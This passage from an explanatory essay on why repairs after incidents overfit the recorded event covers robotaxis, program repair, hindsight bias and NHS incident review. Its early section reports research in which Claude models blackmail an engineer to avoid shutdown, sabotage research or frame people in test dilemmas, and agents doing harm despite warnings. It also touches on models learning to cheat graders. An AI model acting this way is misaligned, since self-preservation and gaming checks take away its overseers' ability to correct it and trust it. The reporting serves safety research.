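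Asking a simulated user to approve risky actions prevented all the harm, though Wang and colleagues did not try to bypass this defence. The approval step also made the agents less useful. For example, GPT-5.6-luna finished its task in 7 of 27 runs (26%) with it, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence.

Warnings had mixed results. In the replications that each model failed most often, harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of runs when the user's message repeated the rule. A note that named the hazard and its consequence, such as the tests deleting the live database, reduced harm to one run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the rate remained as high as 62% for the other models. Somebody also has to know about the hazard to write the note, so this repair suits hazards already on record but doesn't help with new ones.

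### Training on the test

Developers can also retrain the model itself, and Anthropic has tested whether such a repair carries over to other situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from the known failure that Claude models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas to protect themselves or their goals. They might blackmail an engineer who was about to shut them down, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did this kind of harm in 22% of runs, averaged over three such dilemmas.

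The obvious fix was to generate thousands of similar dilemmas and train the model on examples of an AI behaving well in them. Kutasov and colleagues compared several versions of this with a less direct method, in which a person faces the dilemma and the model advises them. They measured the training data in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Added training examples | Tokens | Harmful behaviour on the test |
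|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas and discusses its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of an AI behaving well and discussing its values | About 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two methods look equally good on this test, but Kutasov and colleagues also ran separate automated audits, which cover a broader range of misbehaviour. In those audits, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained to give advice did best on the overall measure, with about a twenty-eighth as much added training data. Released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it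 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

Training on advice that differed from the test helped little unless Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, harmful behaviour on the test was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. They think the model has to learn the reasons for good behaviour as well as see examples of it. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Few of these resembled the test, yet the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. With the constitution documents, the improvement also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

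These results come from one company's models, mostly its small and medium-sized ones, and the audits are a limited set of tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. If Bengio is right about the cause of OpenAI's incidents, advice and stories would not remove the need for a better grader. Anthropic has since used AI agents to repair ten alignment failures automatically, but did not test whether the repairs last through extensive training on other tasks.

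Training a model on the test can also hide a wider problem. A model that blackmails people in a fictional dilemma probably has such a problem, but developers can no longer use the test to detect it once they have trained the blackmail away. As of May 2026, Anthropic had trained only two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on such dilemmas. It left the dilemmas out of later models' training, so the test can still provide independent evidence about those models.

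## Why a repair can fit one incident and miss the hazard

Training a Claude model on dilemmas like those in a test made it behave better on the test but not in wider audits. Similarly, a map edit that protects one driveway leaves the hazard in place elsewhere. Both repairs prevent the recorded failure, which is the easiest result to check but only weak evidence that the hazard is gone.

### Three tests of a repair

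An overfitted repair passes a replay of the recorded incident but fails on other instances of the hazard, including ones nobody has seen yet, or makes ordinary operation less safe. Engineers therefore have to test a repair on the recorded incident, on other instances of the hazard, and in ordinary operation.

Suppose the invented taxi that clipped a chain had logged four lidar points from the chain, about 70 cm above the ground. The engineers change the filter to keep any cluster of four or more points near that height, and in the replay the taxi stops. They then simulate 200 scenes with other thin barriers, such as ropes, cables and sagging chains, some in rain. They also run the old and new software on recordings of a million miles of ordinary driving.

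| Test | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded incident | Hits the chain | Stops |
| 200 scenes with other thin barriers | Stops in 40 | Stops in 54 |
| Hard braking for nothing in a million ordinary miles | 20 times | 65 times |

Most of the ropes and cables return only two or three points, or hang at a different height, so the new filter still discards them. Spray and leaves often return more than four points, so the car brakes for them.

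A company that ran only the replay would record the new filter as a complete success, but the taxi still fails to stop in 146 of the 200 scenes, down from 160. Suppose the fleet drives two million miles a week and hits ten thin barriers a year. The drop of about 9% in failures might prevent one of those ten collisions. The filter also causes 90 more needless stops a week, and if one in 500 of those leads to a collision from behind, the fleet will have about nine extra collisions a year.

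### What hindsight does to the evidence

The engineers chose four points at 70 cm because they knew what those points were. Before the collision, the same points were one small cluster among thousands that the car had correctly ignored.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) measured how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of what led up to it. Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the event ended. Four other groups were each told that a different outcome had happened, so most of them were told something false. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than students who were told nothing, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

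The students also rated how much each fact in the account had mattered. One was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated it 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Trying to set the outcome aside hardly helped. When Fischhoff asked people to guess the answers of students who didn't know the ending, the average difference was still 8.7 points.

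An investigator who knows about the chain is likely to treat the four points as a clear warning and to underestimate how many similar clusters were leaves. The repair is then based on a clue that stood out only after the incident.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of the experiment, from 2021, and two failures, one of them from 2025. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but a company can guard against it with little effort. It can cut the log off just before the collision, mix it with logs from uneventful drives, and ask engineers who don't know the outcome what the car should do in each. If they can't pick out the chain either, a filter based on those four points will probably also make the car brake for harmless objects such as leaves.

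### Learning from a single event

Even an investigator with no hindsight bias has too little data from a single accident. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, points out that one accident may not show whether a condition that preceded it was a warning sign or a coincidence. If it was raining, the map was new and the remote assistant was at the end of a shift, an investigator can't tell from one crash which of these conditions contributed to it.

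*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organisations can learn more from rare events. They can experience the event more richly, for example by collecting accounts from people with different expertise, or they can simulate experience they have not had. Richer accounts can reveal possible causes that one specialist would overlook. However, they give investigators more explanations without more cases to test them on, so even a very detailed report can lead to a repair that fits the incident but misses the hazard.

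Pooling reports gives analysts more real cases to compare. Analysts at NASA's confidential reporting system noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. A gust or a pilot's mistake could have explained one such report, but several suggested that the prescribed distance was too short. The warning did not reach the right people at the FAA, which acted only after several accidents. Tamuz also describes a drawback of pooling. NASA removes the airline's name from each report, so its analysts can't detect a problem that exists at only one airline. A programme inside American Airlines could find and correct such problems.

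### Causes with a convenient remedy

Investigators' findings also depend on what they look for. Investigators using a checklist with sections for operator error, equipment and procedures will tend to find causes of those types, and a perception engineer who examines the chain incident will probably start with the filter.

The choice of remedy introduces another bias. Ideally, investigators identify the causes first and then fix them. Lundberg and colleagues (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, interviewed 22 Swedish accident investigators from several fields about what prevents this. Many investigations stopped at causes for which a practical remedy was already available. This happened more because of the investigators' working conditions than because of faulty thinking, much as with the accidents themselves.

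This habit makes sense for a single case, because a recommendation improves safety only if someone can carry it out. But if every investigation stops at something the company already knows how to fix, such as a map entry or an hour of retraining, maps and training will appear to cause most incidents when the company adds up its reports. A design fault that would take a year to correct may contribute to every incident without being mentioned in any report.

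### A long tail of surprises

Some hazards never repeat in a recognisable form. In a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary fleets that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Both fleets drive a billion miles, and engineers fix every kind of surprise they see.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
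| Kinds seen in a billion miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

The rate that remains after $m$ miles is, on average,

$$R(m) = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i m}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the rate of surprises of kind $i$ per mile and $e^{-\lambda_i m}$ is the chance that the fleet has not met that kind yet. The formula assumes that each fix works perfectly for its own kind and does nothing for any other. Fleet B's engineers make about 1,000 successful repairs and the fleet is hardly any safer. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that such a distribution could defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

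If each repair in fleet B instead covered a family of 100 related kinds, the fleet would meet about 63% of the families in a billion miles, and fixing those would raise the distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles. The number of kinds therefore depends partly on how engineers define the hazard. A company that treats a chain, a rope and a cable as three separate problems has more rare kinds to find and repair.

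Engineers can get a rough idea of which fleet theirs resembles by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the distance driven, an estimate developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Fleet B would have about 990 such kinds in a billion miles, so its estimated remaining rate is 0.99 per million miles, which is correct. Fleet A would have almost none. But the estimate is unreliable when very little risk is left. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that no method can learn the probability of unseen events to within a given percentage without assumptions about how rare events are distributed.

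Nobody knows how long the real tail is, and Koopman put a question mark beside it on his slide. Waymo's recalls don't look much like fleet B, because Waymo's cars entered closed lanes and passed school buses many times. A broad repair should be able to reduce these recurring problems.

### How automated repairs overfit

Overfitting is easier to measure in ordinary software than on the road. Researchers can give a repair tool some of a program's tests, then run the repaired program on the rest.

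In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues did this with 998 faulty programs that students submitted in a beginners' course. The assignments were tiny, such as finding the middle one of three numbers. Each assignment had two sets of tests, one from the instructor and one that a program generated from a correct solution. Two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, changed a program by deleting lines or copying lines from elsewhere in it until it passed all the tests they were given.

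Every finished repair passed all the tests its tool had been given, but the median repair from either tool passed only 75% of the tests held back. The tools produced worse repairs when they received a smaller share of the instructor's tests. The instructor's tests also led to much better repairs than the generated tests did, perhaps because the instructor wrote them from the assignment's requirements rather than from one solution's code.

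When a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were more likely to break something than to fix something. A program that passes 95% of its tests has few faults left to fix and a lot of working behavior that a change could break. Driving software that has completed millions of ordinary trips is in a similar position, although results from student exercises of about 20 lines can't show how large the risk is there. The students also overfitted when they repaired their own programs, and the tools did no worse than the students.

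Motwani, Soto and colleagues later tested four repair tools on real Java programs and found overfitting there too (*Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*).

Language models write far better repairs than those tools, but a smaller version of the problem remains. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined repairs to real Python projects that were written by three AI systems and accepted by the benchmark. The benchmark had run only some of the developers' tests, and 7.8% of the repairs failed when the researchers ran the full set. Almost 30% behaved differently from the developers' own repair on at least one input. A different repair can still be correct, because a bug can have several good solutions, but manual checks found that more than a quarter of these were certainly wrong. Altogether, the benchmark had overstated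 the systems' success rates by about six percentage points.

Also in 2025, Yu and colleagues used a language model to write extra tests for the same family of benchmarks and found 345 accepted repairs that were wrong. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a benchmark with the same gaps in its tests would not show how many they still make.

### Rules that pile up

Organisations also make the opposite mistake and apply a repair too widely. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that serious incidents often led to blanket requirements, which companies applied far beyond the work that had gone wrong. Researchers use "safety clutter" for procedures and paperwork that exist in the name of safety but don't make the work safer.

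Requirements are easier to add after an accident than to remove later, because whoever removes one may be blamed for the next accident, so old rules stay. One safety coordinator described a policy that "does not match what we actually do now". AIHS also counts false beliefs as clutter, including the belief, seen at Texas City, that the rate of recordable injuries indicates the risk of serious ones.

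Unnecessary safety procedures take time from useful precautions and lead people to treat safety rules as a formality. In software, the problem is that rules can interfere with one another. A fleet with 20 incident-specific rules has 190 pairs of rules that could conflict, and with 100 rules it has 4,950. For example, a rule requiring a wide gap beside parked lorries may push the car towards a lane that another rule requires it to avoid. Testing each rule against the incident that prompted it would not find the conflict.

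### Precautions and their limits

Engineers can write down the hazard before anyone proposes a fix. For the chain, they might write that the car does not reliably stop for barriers less than 3 cm thick, wherever people hang them. This gives them something to test and makes it harder to narrow the problem to suit a convenient fix. Waymo's first freeway restriction applied only in Phoenix, but engineers describing the hazard would have had little reason to name a city. However, people can describe only the hazards they have recognised. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) makes a related criticism of industry safety standards, which emphasise specifically identified hazards although driverless cars operate in an open world.

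Engineers can vary an incident in simulation, a modern form of the simulated experience that March and colleagues described. This can show within hours that a repair is too narrow, but engineers vary only what they think might matter. For example, changing the light, the traffic and the position of the bus in Waymo's autumn violations would not have produced the January violation, in which a remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

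Held-out scenes guard against unconscious tuning, as long as the engineers don't keep reusing them. Suppose a repair handles 80% of a hazard's instances. Its chance of passing 20 independent held-out scenes is $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%. But if the engineers try 60 repairs of that quality, they have about a 50% chance of finding one that passes all 20, even though it still fails in 20% of the hazard's instances. Each reuse makes the held-out set more like training data, so the company needs a supply of new scenes and a record of how often it has used the old ones.

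Regression tests check whether a repair has harmed ordinary operation. They are relatively easy to generate because the old software's behaviour serves as the expected result. They can't show whether the repair covers other cases of the same hazard, because the old behaviour was wrong in those cases. This is why FixDrive's run through 269 other scenarios left that question open.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, starts from control instead of from past failures. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Analysts then draw a diagram of everyone and everything that can give a command, with the feedback each receives. For every command they ask how it could be dangerous:

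- The controller doesn't give it when the system needs it.
- The controller gives it when it creates a hazard.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

When a car is waiting at a school bus, a command to drive on is dangerous while children may be crossing, whether it comes from the planning software or a remote assistant. The diagram would include both, so analysts would have to consider, before any incident, what happens if the remote assistant is wrong. This is easy to say in hindsight, and an analyst who left remote assistance off the diagram would have missed this danger. The method also produces long lists of scenarios without estimating their probabilities, so engineers still need incident and mileage data to decide what to fix first.

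Old repairs need checking too. A company can set a review date for each rule it added as a repair, then rerun its simulations with the rule switched off. If the results don't change, the rule may be obsolete, or the simulations may not include the situation it was meant for. An absence of incidents on the road is also ambiguous, because the rule may be preventing them.

### When a narrow fix is the better one

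Narrow repairs have advantages. A map edit takes minutes, anyone can check it, and the worst likely result is a detour. After one incident, engineers rarely know how far the hazard extends, so a broad repair involves more guesswork. It also affects more ordinary driving, where a small error can do more harm than the original hazard. In the invented example, even a filter that caught every thin barrier would have prevented ten slow collisions with barriers but caused nine rear-end collisions, if it led to as much needless braking.

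For most hazards, it makes sense to make the narrow repair at once and keep working on the broad one. For example, a hazard might cause one incident a week. A narrow repair that is available immediately would prevent 20% of those incidents, and a broad repair that takes ten weeks to build would prevent 80%.

| Repairs made | Expected incidents in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | 52 |
| Narrow only | 42 |
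| Broad only | 18 |
| Narrow, then broad | 16 |

The narrow repair is worth making, but stopping there leaves about 25 preventable incidents a year. Companies may be tempted to stop because the repair prevents the exact event people complained about. Keeping the incident open until someone has tested the repair on other instances of the hazard would maintain some of the pressure on companies to address the whole hazard.

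If the broad repair might itself cause two incidents a month, its advantage almost disappears. It would add about 19 incidents over the remaining 42 weeks, bringing the total to 36 if the company installs the narrow repair first, compared with 42 if it uses only the narrow repair. A company with that much doubt about a broad repair should test it longer or install it in only a few cars.

### From single incidents to themes in English hospitals

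England's National Health Service overhauled how it investigates incidents partly because many reports on single incidents had led to little improvement. Under a 2015 framework, hospitals had to investigate every incident that met the definition of "serious", normally within 60 working days. They usually used root cause analysis, which works backwards from one event. A hospital could write many separate reports on similar falls, each with its own action plan, and the deadline put more pressure on staff to finish reports than to make changes.

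In August 2022 NHS England published a replacement, the *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, and asked organisations to adopt it by autumn 2023. Each organisation now reviews its incidents, complaints and other evidence, then plans which risks to investigate in depth. It can study similar incidents together. Where it already understands why something keeps happening, it can spend the time on improvement instead of another investigation. Some events still require an individual investigation, including deaths more likely than not due to problems in care.

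Falls illustrate the advantage of looking for themes. A single fall may seem to have happened because the patient ignored advice to ring for help. If 25 of the last 40 falls happened at night on the way to the toilet, reminding that patient is the wrong repair. But a theme needs several similar cases, so this approach is weaker for a rare event that reveals something new. It also gives hospitals more freedom to choose what they investigate, which they could use to avoid uncomfortable subjects.

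NHS England tried an early version of the framework with a group of volunteers before publishing the final one. From the trial, it mainly learned how to introduce the change, which needed about a year of preparation and staff trained in new methods. The trial did not establish that patients suffered less harm. A simple before-and-after comparison can't establish that either, because hospitals stopped classifying incidents as "serious" in the old way and NHS England replaced the national reporting system during the same period.

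### Hollnagel, Leveson and the study of normal work

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel would also study work that goes well. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he argues that if something fails once in 10,000 attempts, an organisation that looks only at failures ignores the other 9,999. People constantly adjust what they do to cope with missing information, time pressure and faulty equipment. These adjustments usually succeed, but occasionally the same ones lead to an accident. An investigator who studies only the accident may ban a practice that normally keeps the system safe.

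Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022) makes this case with an example from air traffic control. In sector Blue, 70% of incidents happen while aircraft are climbing or descending, and aircraft spend 70% of their flight time doing so. In sector Red, 50% of incidents happen while aircraft are climbing or descending, but this takes up 10% of their flight time. An hour of climbing or descending is therefore no riskier than an hour of level flight in Blue, but nine times as risky in Red. Judging by the incident percentages alone, most people asked in workshops would work on Blue first, so the repair would go to the wrong sector.

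The foundation adds that people can't fully describe their own skills, so engineers who automate a job should watch people do it as well as ask them about it. For a robotaxi company, that could mean studying how human drivers pass a blocked driveway or behave near a school bus, including the small adjustments that never appear in a crash report.

Leveson replied in *Safety III* (2020) that Hollnagel's picture of traditional safety work is a caricature. For decades, engineers in aviation and defence have analysed hazards before accidents happen, and those methods made commercial flying very safe. She agrees that human flexibility prevents accidents, but it also contributes to some, and she would rather design systems that don't depend on people stepping in to prevent accidents. In her view, studying successful operations is an inefficient way to find hazards, because a dangerous operation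 and a safe one can look identical until something goes wrong.

Her objection is strong for engineered systems. At Texas City, operators filled the tower beyond the range of its gauge during most start-ups, without causing an explosion. Someone who studied those start-ups as examples of successful work could have concluded that experienced operators knew how to manage a high level. Only someone who already understood what an overfilled tower could do would have recognized the danger. Even that person would have needed the records of ordinary start-ups to discover how often operators filled the tower that high, because BP's accident reports did not cover those start-ups.

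Hollnagel's approach therefore seems most useful for working out how often a known hazard arises and what keeps it under control, and Leveson's for deciding what counts as a hazard. Robotaxi companies can record every trip, so they have unusually good data for both. They would learn far more about a new filter by counting how often their cars meet a thin barrier and stop than by waiting for another incident with a chain.
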